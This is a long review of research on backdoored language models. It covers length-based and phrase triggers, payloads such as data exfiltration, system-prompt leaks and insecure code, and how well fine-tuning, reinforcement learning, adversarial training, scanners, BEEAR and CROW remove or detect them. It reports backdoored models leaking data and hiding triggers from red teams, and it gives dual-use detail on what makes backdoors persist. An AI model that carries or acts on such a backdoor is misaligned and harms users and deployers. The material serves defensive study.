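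Ordinary data can also contain a trigger by accident. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Language models use information about the position of each token to track word order, so a backdoor can respond to position without any suspicious words in the text. To check that position was responsible, the researchers tripled the spacing between the position numbers that the model received for short inputs. The backdoor then activated every time, even though the words were the same.

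A length trigger can go off without an attacker present, because a user can set it off just by continuing the conversation. In one test, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model try to email the conversation to an outside address once it grew long enough. The model produced a working command to do this in 1% of trials with conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of trials with conversations of 700 or more.

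To test whether a backdoor would survive further training, the researchers used a different payload, in which the model revealed its system prompt (the hidden instructions from whoever deployed it) when an input reached about 64 tokens. Before further training, it did this every time on inputs slightly above that length. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean starting point, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

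Many news articles are longer than 64 tokens, so the clean data probably included many inputs that met the trigger condition, all with ordinary answers. If so, an attack success rate of 40% is more worrying than it would be if the trigger were a rare string that the model never saw during clean training. But Wen and colleagues tried only one later task, and a task closer to the original one might have had a different effect.

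Another of their experiments suggests why a length trigger can withstand contradictory examples. They mixed 100 correctly labelled examples that met the length condition into the planting data. ASR fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% when it was any length above a minimum. The researchers attribute this to the model learning the broader trigger from examples spread over many lengths, and so treating the contradictory ones as outliers. Clean examples that contain the trigger may therefore not help much if they cover only a small part of the conditions that activate the backdoor.

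### The view that simple realignment is enough

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. Their survey of attacks and defences, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reviews three kinds of attack that poison instruction data and then states that "implanted backdoors can be eliminated through simple realignment", meaning another round of training on safety examples.

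The evidence cited for this claim is weaker than the wording suggests. It comes from two earlier studies of models that had lost their safety training through fine-tuning. Such a model complies with harmful requests with or without a trigger, so a routine audit reveals the fault and training on safety examples directly targets it. A backdoored model can refuse the same requests during the audit and training, and comply only when the trigger appears.

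The survey also describes several backdoors that survived further fine-tuning. One attack poisoned the instructions themselves, and its backdoor still activated at high rates after fine-tuning on other datasets, although Li and colleagues say realignment eliminates this group of attacks. In BadAgent, a backdoor for agents that use web pages and operating systems, retraining on clean data hardly lowered ASR. SFT worked better on Zhan and colleagues' coding agent, cutting ASR from 100% to 20%, but it did not come close to eliminating the backdoor. Li and colleagues also list an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model.

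Their most useful evidence is a study by Cao and colleagues of backdoors that unlocked harmful answers in Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-turbo. Backdoors with short triggers were nearly useless after one round of realignment, while those with sentence-length triggers kept a high attack success rate through several rounds.

Cao and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' middle layers. With a short trigger, the internal signals mainly reflected the harmful request. Safety training on similar requests therefore changed the pathway that the backdoor used, even though the training data did not include the trigger. With a longer trigger, the signals mainly reflected the trigger, and the safety examples had little effect on that pathway.

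Even when a backdoor makes a model give harmful answers, safety fine-tuning has a good chance of removing it only if the model processes requests containing the trigger much like the requests in the safety data.

### Why the outcomes differ so much

The content of the fine-tuning data explains much of the spread. The fastest and most reliable reductions came from data that included the trigger or opposed the payload, sometimes with only 100 examples. Data that did neither could take 100,000 examples to work, or fail altogether. Pirate training, the main exception, did neither and still worked quickly, but it made the model talk in a way no developer would want, and the effect lasted only while the model kept talking that way.

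The number of examples used to plant a backdoor probably matters too. Souly and colleagues and the replication team both tried ordinary SFT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got opposite results. Souly and colleagues needed around 100 poisoned examples to plant their backdoor, while the replication team used 50,000 triggered examples for the one that survived every removal attempt. Training on that many examples would plausibly make the backdoor loss very low, and Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with a lower loss before SFT survived it better.

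The payloads also differed. Souly and colleagues' backdoor unlocked a variety of harmful answers, whereas the Llama backdoor produced one fixed phrase. This difference may be part of the reason the results diverged, because when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoors, fixed-sentence backdoors barely weakened. No experiment has varied the amount of planting and the type of payload separately in the same model, so how much each contributed is unknown.

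Other differences have no good explanation yet. Distilled reasoning seems to have opposite effects in Claude and Llama. The effect of model size reverses between studies, and the evidence for the optimiser's effect comes from a single comparison. Each row of the replication's table describes one model with a planted backdoor, so chance variation in the training run that planted it could explain some of the pattern.

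Souly and colleagues found that twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama if they came before the clean data, but not if they came after it. This is surprising because clean data that come later could erase the backdoor. The researchers suggest that clean fine-tuning makes a new backdoor harder to learn, but they do not know how.

The returning backdoors are the hardest result to explain. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the replication team saw backdoors return at lower learning rates too. The training error jumped as the backdoor began to come back in some runs but not in others, so it was not a reliable warning sign.

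## Preference training and reinforcement learning

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. Developers use it to make models safer, by rewarding harmless and honest answers, and to make them better at tasks, by rewarding finished work such as a repaired program. Safety training is more likely to penalise behaviour that resembles a payload, but most of the recent experiments on agents use task training.

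### What the training optimises

In RLHF, the reward model is the separate model that learns to predict people's judgements, and it gives any response a numerical score. In the standard version, which Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

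A gap of 2 points means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the judgements.

The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, then responds to a set of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights to increase

average reward − *β* × drift

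Drift measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the responses the policy now produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become since training began. The coefficient *β* sets the size of the penalty for drift. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those in its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough may start to produce nonsense that scores well.

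Task-directed training usually replaces the reward model with a program that checks the work. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. To score each attempt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of four succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Training then makes all actions in the successful attempts more likely and all actions in the failed ones less likely. If all four attempts earn the same reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

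### Why a backdoor can pass through

Reinforcement learning without the trigger has the same problem as SFT, because the payload almost never appears. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter agent attempted coding tasks about 19,200 times during reinforcement learning. If it had uploaded the settings file without a trigger once in every 10,000 attempts, training would have had about two opportunities to discourage the upload. Both would have involved inputs without the trigger, so training might have made untriggered uploads rarer without weakening the agent's response to the trigger.

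Suppose the trigger does appear in a training task, and the agent uploads the file, then fixes the bug. If the grading program checks only the fix, the attempt gets full marks, and GRPO makes everything the agent did more likely, including the upload. When an attempt with an upload fails, GRPO makes the upload less likely. If uploads are equally common in successful and failed attempts, these effects cancel out on average and the backdoor stays about as strong as it was. Training would discourage the upload only if uploading made the agent more likely to fail.

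The drift penalty favours whatever the model did before. For any prompt in the training set, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty satisfies

new odds of payload = old odds × e^((*r*_payload − *r*_normal) / *β*)

where the odds compare the payload with a normal response. Suppose a triggered prompt produces the payload 95% of the time, and *β* is 0.3, the value that Sanderson and colleagues used for PPO. If the reward model scores the payload 2 points below the normal response, the ideal policy produces the payload only about 2% of the time. If the two score the same, the rate stays at 95%.

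This formula applies only to prompts in the training set, so if none of them contains the trigger, triggered behaviour receives neither a reward nor a penalty. The penalty can still protect a backdoor indirectly by limiting how far the weights move, but a backdoor can survive without that protection. Zhan and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) removed the penalty altogether, and a short run of GRPO on clean tasks still left the attack success rate of two backdoored coding models almost unchanged.

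### How DPO differs

In DPO, the policy does not generate responses during training. The software takes a fixed pair of responses and compares how much the probability of each has changed since training began:

margin = *β* × [ln(*p*₊ / *p*₊⁰) − ln(*p*₋ / *p*₋⁰)]

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the policy's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and the superscript 0 marks their initial values. Training increases the margin, and including the initial probabilities discourages drift from the starting policy, much as PPO's penalty does.

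DPO can reduce the probability of text that the model would never have produced on a given prompt, because the rejected response is already in the data. PPO can penalise a bad response only after the policy produces it. At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, so DPO weights every pair equally, including pairs where the model already strongly favours the better response.

DPO could help more than PPO against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it would still train the model to make such answers less likely even if the model refuses harmful requests until it encounters the trigger. DPO has little advantage over PPO when the payload rarely appears in preference data, as with the settings-file upload.

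### Coding agents after SFT and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tracked the TEST MODE backdoor through both stages in agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, all built on Qwen coding models. They trained each agent with 3,000 clean SFT updates, then 150 GRPO updates with four attempts per task. The main test inserted the comment at a random point in a coding session. A second test inserted it at the first possible point, when the agent had little earlier work to draw on.

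| Agent | Position of trigger | ASR before clean training | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Random | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 3B | First possible | Not reported | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | Random | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 7B | First possible | Not reported | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | Random | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 30B | First possible | Not reported | 6% | 12% |

Nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning changed the random-position results by at most one session in 100, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from no change. None of the agents produced the payload in the 100 matching sessions without the trigger, so a developer who ran only ordinary sessions would have had no warning of the backdoor.

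The rise from 6% to 12% in the largest agent is harder to interpret. With two separate samples of 100 sessions, a gap that large would arise by chance fairly often. Zhan and colleagues used the same sessions both times, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but they do not report how many sessions changed. The evidence for a real increase is strongest if only six sessions changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Since the rise is also the largest of six changes, it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor.

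An earlier version of the experiment gives somewhat better evidence. In that version, the data used to plant the backdoor, test it and run SFT partly overlapped, and more of the backdoor survived SFT. Reinforcement learning then raised ASR from 40% to 44% in the 7B agent and from 49% to 55% in the 3B agent. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point, ASR in the 7B agent rose from 51% to 70%. That 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance in which 100 sessions the researchers tested, but it might not recur if they repeated the training run.

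The researchers do not settle on a cause. They note that the 2024 sleeper-agents study also found a slight increase in one configuration and considered both noise and improved capability as explanations. Capability could plausibly matter here too, because the test counts a success only if the agent issues a correctly formed command with the right file and address. An agent that gets better at issuing commands might therefore score higher even if it recognises the trigger no more often than before.

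The experiment also may not show much about reinforcement learning in general. The learning rate was at most 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate during SFT, and there were a twentieth as many updates. Added up over all updates, the learning rates in SFT come to at least 2,000 times the total for reinforcement learning. This comparison is crude because it ignores the direction of each update, but it suggests that reinforcement learning had little opportunity to weaken the backdoor through drift. Reinforcement learning also didn't improve performance on standard problems. The 3B agent solved 20 of 300 both before and after, and the 30B agent went from 16 to 14.

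Zhan and colleagues tested one agent framework and one payload, with an attacker who knew what kind of work the agent would do. They say that longer training or different data might eliminate the backdoor. Large-scale commercial reinforcement learning, such as that used for Cursor's Composer 2, would change the model far more than 150 small updates do.

### A customer-service agent that improved

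*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which reinforcement learning clearly worked. The model was an agent that handles retail requests, such as changing an order, by calling software tools. The researchers planted a backdoor during SFT, with poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean data. When the agent read a trigger passage of privacy-policy text in a customer's record, it sent the customer's details to an outside address and carried on with the request.

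They then ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, none of which contained the trigger, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Hu and colleagues similarly found that DPO and GRPO made little difference to backdoors from pretraining.

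This answers the objection that the training was too weak to change anything. But with ASR so close to 100%, reinforcement learning might have made the payload somewhat less likely without changing the measured rate. Zhan and colleagues' agents started this stage at 20% or below in the main test, where a modest change in either direction would have been easier to see. The two experiments together are therefore stronger evidence than either alone.

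Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the reward. The agent can leak the data and still complete the task, so rewarding completion does not discourage the leak. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment did not test whether it explains the result. The training tasks did not contain the trigger, so even a reward that heavily penalised leaks would have had almost nothing to penalise. A proper test would put the trigger in the training tasks and compare a payload that interferes with the work against one that does not.

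The researchers had a suitable payload for the comparison in a separate experiment, where they trained a web-browsing agent to go to the attacker's website when it encountered the trigger. When triggered, the agent left its task and completed only 5% of tasks. Rewarding task completion would discourage this behaviour if the trigger appeared in training, but the researchers did not run reinforcement learning on this agent.

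For future work, they suggest rewarding the individual steps of a task as well as the outcome, which could catch an agent that leaks data on the way to a correct result. This would work only if the agent took the harmful step during training, so it would need to be combined with some way of making the trigger appear.

Clean SFT worked less well against the backdoors in their experiments than in Zhan and colleagues'. After training on up to 5,000 clean examples, the retail agents still had an ASR above 90%, and the web agents stayed at 100% even when the clean data came from the same collection the researchers had poisoned. Short training at a low learning rate may explain much of the gap for the retail agents. The longest run had roughly 310 updates at a fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' SFT learning rate, and the researchers had planted the backdoor with a great deal of poisoned data.

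Reinforcement learning can affect a backdoor when the reward concerns the backdoor itself. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), models earned a reward for proposing text that would trigger their own backdoor. Their rewards started near zero and rose to between 0.7 and 0.9 for five types of backdoor. Scoring the proposals requires a way to recognise the payload, which a developer who only rewards completed tasks does not have.

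### Safety-directed training

Sanderson and colleagues obtained a much more encouraging result. Their backdoor made models comply with harmful requests when the prompt included an ordinary-sounding phrase. They planted it in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by replacing some refusals in the SFT data with harmful answers. When they replaced 2% of 4,500 refusals, the models gave harmful answers to over 90% of requests with the trigger but still refused the same requests without it.

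They then trained the models on clean preference data from Anthropic, in which judges had chosen the less harmful of two responses. Both DPO and PPO brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. For DPO, they compared the models using a backdoor planted with only about 22 examples, but the smallest Qwen model gave the same result when they replaced up to 4% of the refusals.

The payload probably explains most of the difference from the agent experiments. The preference data contained many harmful requests and marked the more harmful answers as worse, so DPO trained directly against the kind of text the backdoor produced. The reason PPO worked is less obvious, since the models already refused harmful requests without the trigger. Perhaps the new prompts differed enough from the refusal examples that the models gave some harmful answers, which received low scores.

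Two other differences may have helped. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with at most a few hundred examples, so it may have been weak from the start. They also ran DPO at ten times the peak learning rate that Zhan and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, which lets the model drift further. No one has run safety-directed and task-directed training on the same backdoored model with similar updates, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the preferences themselves.

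In the 2024 sleeper-agents study, by contrast, backdoors that inserted security holes into code survived PPO with a reward for helpful, honest and harmless responses. These contrasting findings are compatible if safety-directed training mainly removes payloads that resemble what it penalises. A request for code looks harmless, and a reward model trained on general judgements about conversations may not detect a subtle security hole in the answer.

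Those two studies provide most of the direct evidence on safety-directed reinforcement learning, but both offer limited evidence about current systems. Sanderson and colleagues' largest models had 8 billion parameters, and their PPO runs trained only a small set of added weights. The 2024 models are now more than two years old, and the Llama replication used SFT. Recent papers can make the evidence look broader than it is because they draw on the same 2024 experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) relies on them to conclude that post-training does not reliably clean a model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) relies on them to suggest that safety training gives little gradient signal against a backdoor. The gradient-signal explanation is sound for triggers and payloads that never come up in training, but Sanderson and colleagues'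 results are a good reason not to apply it to every backdoor.

### When the preference data are corrupted too

In all of these experiments, the developer's later data were clean. Sanderson and colleagues also tested the effect of reversing a small share of the preference judgements on prompts that contain the trigger. The reward model then learns to score harmful answers above safe ones whenever the trigger is present. In STPA terms, the training software receives false feedback, as the Mars lander's software did, and it pushes the model towards giving harmful answers when the trigger appears.

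Attack success rose sharply from near zero under both methods. With DPO, reversed judgements could produce a strong backdoor on their own, and an earlier backdoor from SFT made this easier. With PPO, reversing up to 5% of the judgements had very little effect on models without an earlier backdoor. Models that had one mostly kept it, although the smallest Qwen model still resisted the attack. A developer who tested the SFT data and the preference data separately could therefore have found little wrong with either and still ended up with a backdoored model.

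Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their main experiments do not quite show this. The reversed judgements were present from the start of preference training, so they may have kept the backdoor active. To show that a deactivated backdoor can return, researchers would have to finish the clean training first and then corrupt a later stage.

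In an experiment of this kind, the study's researchers planted a backdoor during SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the judgements reversed. The corrupted PPO stage did not bring the backdoor back in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. This is some evidence that clean DPO did more than hide the backdoor, although retraining directly on poisoned examples, as Min and colleagues did with image classifiers, would be a harder test.

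The researchers left GRPO out of these experiments because a program supplies its rewards, so there are no preference judgements for an attacker to reverse. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with such rewards can also introduce a backdoor, so a developer who uses it still has to know where the training tasks came from.

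## Red-teaming, adversarial training and methods built to remove backdoors

Adversarial training starts with a deliberate search for backdoors, which supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rarely include. Testers or a program look for inputs that make the model behave badly, the developer trains the model to respond properly to them, and the search begins again on the updated model. In STPA terms, the search supplies the feedback that ordinary training lacks, but the quality of that feedback depends on the quality of the search. If no test contains the trigger, the team may grow more confident in a model that is no safer.

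*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests, but only if the prompt begins with a planted two-word phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase. Blind guessing is hopeless for longer triggers. Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows roughly 3 × 10²² five-token strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

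### How much a clean test result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model from an outside supplier has a backdoor, and red-teaming then finds nothing. Let *p* be the prior chance of a backdoor and *d* the chance that the search would have exposed one if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

chance of a backdoor after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

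If the tests could never contain the trigger, *d* is zero and the chance of a backdoor stays at 1%, however many tests the team runs. If the search would find the trigger half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a search that finds about 90% of backdoors.

A second search with the same 50% success rate would halve the figure again only if the two searches miss backdoors for unrelated reasons. Two teams that both write everyday requests in English will tend to miss the same triggers. *d* also depends on the kind of trigger. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding an input-length trigger, which may go off in any long conversation, but is less likely to find one that requires a string of rare punctuation.

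### When adversarial training hides a backdoor

The 2024 sleeper-agents study also tested adversarial training. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived it, and in some cases the training taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find.

This can happen because many backdoors respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested this with random pieces of a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more trigger tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

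A red team is more likely to find one of these near misses than the exact trigger. If the developer then trains the model to respond normally to the near misses, the training can succeed either by removing the backdoor or by teaching the model to tell the near misses from the real trigger. In the second case, the backdoor remains but the next round of red-teaming finds fewer problems, so the team's understanding of how the model works gets less accurate as the test results improve.

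Later papers often repeat the 2024 finding, but there is little new evidence for it. The 2026 replication with Llama models tested only SFT. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment on two Llama-2-7B models whose backdoors unlocked harmful answers. One model's trigger came at the end of the prompt and the other's at the start, and both were 12 tokens long. The researchers searched for a single string that would unlock harmful answers when added to the end of any prompt, then trained the model to refuse even when that string was present. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) with the real trigger on 120 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge.

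| Position of real trigger | ASR before | After training against a 3-token string | After training against a 12-token string |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 83% | 55% | 3% |
| Start of prompt | 77% | 78% | 72% |

The training worked well when the search used the right length and position, but it hardly changed the attack success rate when the position was wrong. The longer searches took more than 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. These results don't contradict the 2024 finding, since Zeng and colleagues did not measure how the models responded to near misses. They also used one string for every prompt, whereas the 2024 study generated different attacks for different prompts.

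### Searching for an unknown trigger

Developers who have a model's weights can search for backdoors more effectively than by guessing. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches from the US programme. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computation, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

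An early contest showed how much trigger inversion can depend on outside help. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams tried to find the triggers in five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. The organisers had poisoned the preference data so that adding a secret string to the end of a request unlocked harmful answers. They scored each team's strings with a reward model and added up the average rewards for the five models. A lower total meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real ones. The best of the twelve teams reached −33.4 and the second −29.7, while the weakest scored about the same as no trigger.

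The second-placed team found one trigger exactly and all of another except its final exclamation mark. Both leading teams compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. All five models came from the same base model, so a token whose embedding differed unusually widely between them was probably part of a trigger. This let the winning team narrow the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models.

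Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would rarely have such closely related models to compare. The teams also knew the payload and the position of the trigger, and the organisers told them that some triggers were readable English. The backdoors were unusually strong because the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data when 5% would have been enough. A team that did not compare embeddings came third, with a score of −20.4.

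Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and samples its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores them on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.
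4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that inserted security holes into code. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most failures occurred because the list of candidate triggers did not include the real one.

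If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. But the researchers had planted 39 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors themselves, all with the same trigger and payload, so the detection rate may not apply to other kinds. If the scanner cannot detect half of the backdoors that a developer might plausibly face, the chance after a clean scan is about 0.56%. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 20%. That matters less than it would for most detectors, because the scanner outputs a string that the developer can test.

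Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first three steps. The fourth uses a tool made to measure insecure code, so a developer would need a suitable test for each other kind of payload, such as an agent uploading a settings file. The researchers also acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed strings as triggers, and that the scanner might miss a trigger that depends on context.

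*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some evidence for this concern. The trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, which a user could express in countless ways. The researchers sampled 512 short outputs from the backdoored model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, and they varied the sampling settings far less than the scanner does, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better.

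A search can also find a string that triggers harmful answers but isn't the planted trigger. The winning team in the 2024 contest found one string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that several backdoored models also gave harmful answers to substitute trigger words. Any of these strings is good grounds for rejecting a model, but it is less clear that a substitute is good enough for repairing one. In Zeng and colleagues' work with a 12-token search, training against an artificial string could suppress the real trigger, but this training had little effect when the real trigger was elsewhere in the prompt.

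### Limits on detection, and removal without it

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical search. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two such results about classifiers trained by a dishonest supplier.

The first applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier can build a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm limited to querying the original and backdoored models will find an input on which they differ. Red-teaming such a model would amount to trying to forge a signature. The guarantee covers only testing from outside, so someone who inspects the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

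The second result holds even when inspectors have the full network and its training data, but only for certain simple models. These models have a first layer of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. A supplier can choose numbers that look random but conceal a backdoor. Distinguishing them from truly random ones would require efficiently solving mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard, including one related to the lattice problems used in cryptography.

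Neither theorem implies that backdoors in language models are undetectable in general. The first shows that an attacker with full control over a model can defeat any test that only queries it. The second does not cover language models whose layers all change during training. An attacker who only adds poisoned documents to a training set has much less control than either theorem assumes. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected most of the backdoors they had planted with poisoned examples.

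A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to avoid its effects. Reese and colleagues credit later work by Goldwasser and colleagues with showing that mitigation might get around some of the difficulty of perfect detection. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input. For any random *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To get an answer for a suspicious input *x*, the defender runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, then subtracts the second answer from the first. With a suitable choice of *r*, each query on its own looks like a random input, so neither is likely to contain the trigger even if *x* does. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, whether because of a backdoor or ordinary error, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of *r* and taking the most common answer lowers the error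 further.

This guarantee depends on what the defender knows about the correct answers and holds regardless of how the attacker built the model. The later work covers linear functions, polynomials and another class with a simple mathematical structure. No comparable formula relates the right answer to one prompt to the right answers to other, random prompts, so the method does not apply to a chatbot or a coding agent. Practical methods for language models are also meant to work without finding the trigger, but they have no proof.

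### Perturbing the model's internal representations

Zeng and colleagues developed BEEAR, a method that searches inside the network instead of searching for trigger words. They compared prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that each trigger shifted the internal representations in a fairly uniform direction. A single artificial shift might therefore mimic the effect of an unknown trigger.

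The defender supplies 400 harmful requests with refusals, the single word "Sure" as an example of how an unwanted answer might begin, and 300 ordinary conversations. The method then alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the weights fixed and looks for a shift, the same for every request, that minimises

average of [loss on "Sure" − loss on the refusal]

A low value means that the shift makes the model likely to comply and unlikely to refuse. In the experiments, the researchers applied the shift to the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. In the second step, the method keeps the shift fixed and changes the weights to minimise

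average loss on refusals, with the shift + average loss on ordinary conversations, without it

The two steps repeat until the model's score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of 10, stops changing. The researchers chose this stopping point because a real defender cannot observe the attack success rate.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
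| Harmful answers, planted in SFT (five models) | 76–83% | 0–7.5% | 3.6–5.6 | 4.2–5.7 |
| Harmful answers, planted in RLHF (two models) | 92–95% | 0.8% | 3.0–3.9 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Insecure code (one model) | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | 4.3 | 4.4 |

BEEAR took about six minutes on eight H100 chips and worked whether the trigger was at the start or end of the prompt. Helpfulness rose in all eight models, but planting the backdoors had probably damaged them, so part of the rise may be recovery from that damage. One model scored 3.6 before treatment and 4.2 afterwards, while the model it came from can reach 6.4. The results therefore do not show how BEEAR would affect the helpfulness of an undamaged model. Zeng and colleagues also note that MT-Bench may miss losses in reasoning and other skills.

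A more serious limitation is that the defender has to describe the bad behaviour in advance. For the insecure-code backdoor, the researchers used 1,000 examples of unsafe code held back from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would not have such a close match. Zeng and colleagues say the method may be less effective if the attacker's goal, such as making the model produce particular web addresses, is very different from what the defender has in mind.

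Latent adversarial training also perturbs the model's hidden representations to bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds this to existing fine-tuning and adversarial training, and reports better removal of unwanted behaviour with little or no loss of performance in typical use. One motivation for perturbing hidden representations is the suspicion that fine-tuning changes only a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay in place. As with BEEAR, however, the developer has to think of an unwanted behaviour before the perturbations can target it.

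### Training for consistency between layers

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) try to avoid specifying the payload as well. They observed that a language model's internal representation normally changes gradually from one layer to the next, but changes more abruptly when a trigger activates a backdoor. CROW trains the model to keep these changes small.

It measures them with a consistency loss, which is the average over tokens and layers of

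1 − cosine similarity between a token's representation in one layer and the next

The consistency loss is zero if the representation keeps pointing in the same direction throughout the network. The defender needs only 100 clean instruction-response pairs. For each batch, the method finds a small change to the input embeddings that increases the consistency loss. It then updates the weights to reduce the ordinary error on the clean text plus *α* times the consistency loss on the altered input, where *α* sets how much consistency counts.

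CROW might work because small disturbances can grow as they pass through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarges a disturbance by 10%, it ends up about 21 times its original size. If the layers do not enlarge it, a trigger is less likely to push the model towards the payload. This explanation depends on the trigger behaving like a small disturbance and the layers responding roughly linearly, so it does not guarantee that CROW will work.

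Min, Pham and colleagues compared CROW with fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, with pruning, and with quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, with backdoors that made the model either express a biased sentiment or refuse to answer.

| Payload and attack | Untreated ASR | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
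| Biased sentiment, BadNets | 65.0% | 21.7% | 38.5% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Biased sentiment, composite trigger | 63.3% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Biased sentiment, average of five attacks | 33.2% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, BadNets | 94.5% | 98.5% | 81.7% | 46.1% | 19.6% |

CROW did best in every row, and each run took less than four minutes on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. It also worked on a backdoor that the earlier methods might not have covered, which made CodeLlama models insert a harmless marker command into Python programs. After treatment, the attack succeeded 0.9% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.0% in the 13-billion-parameter one.

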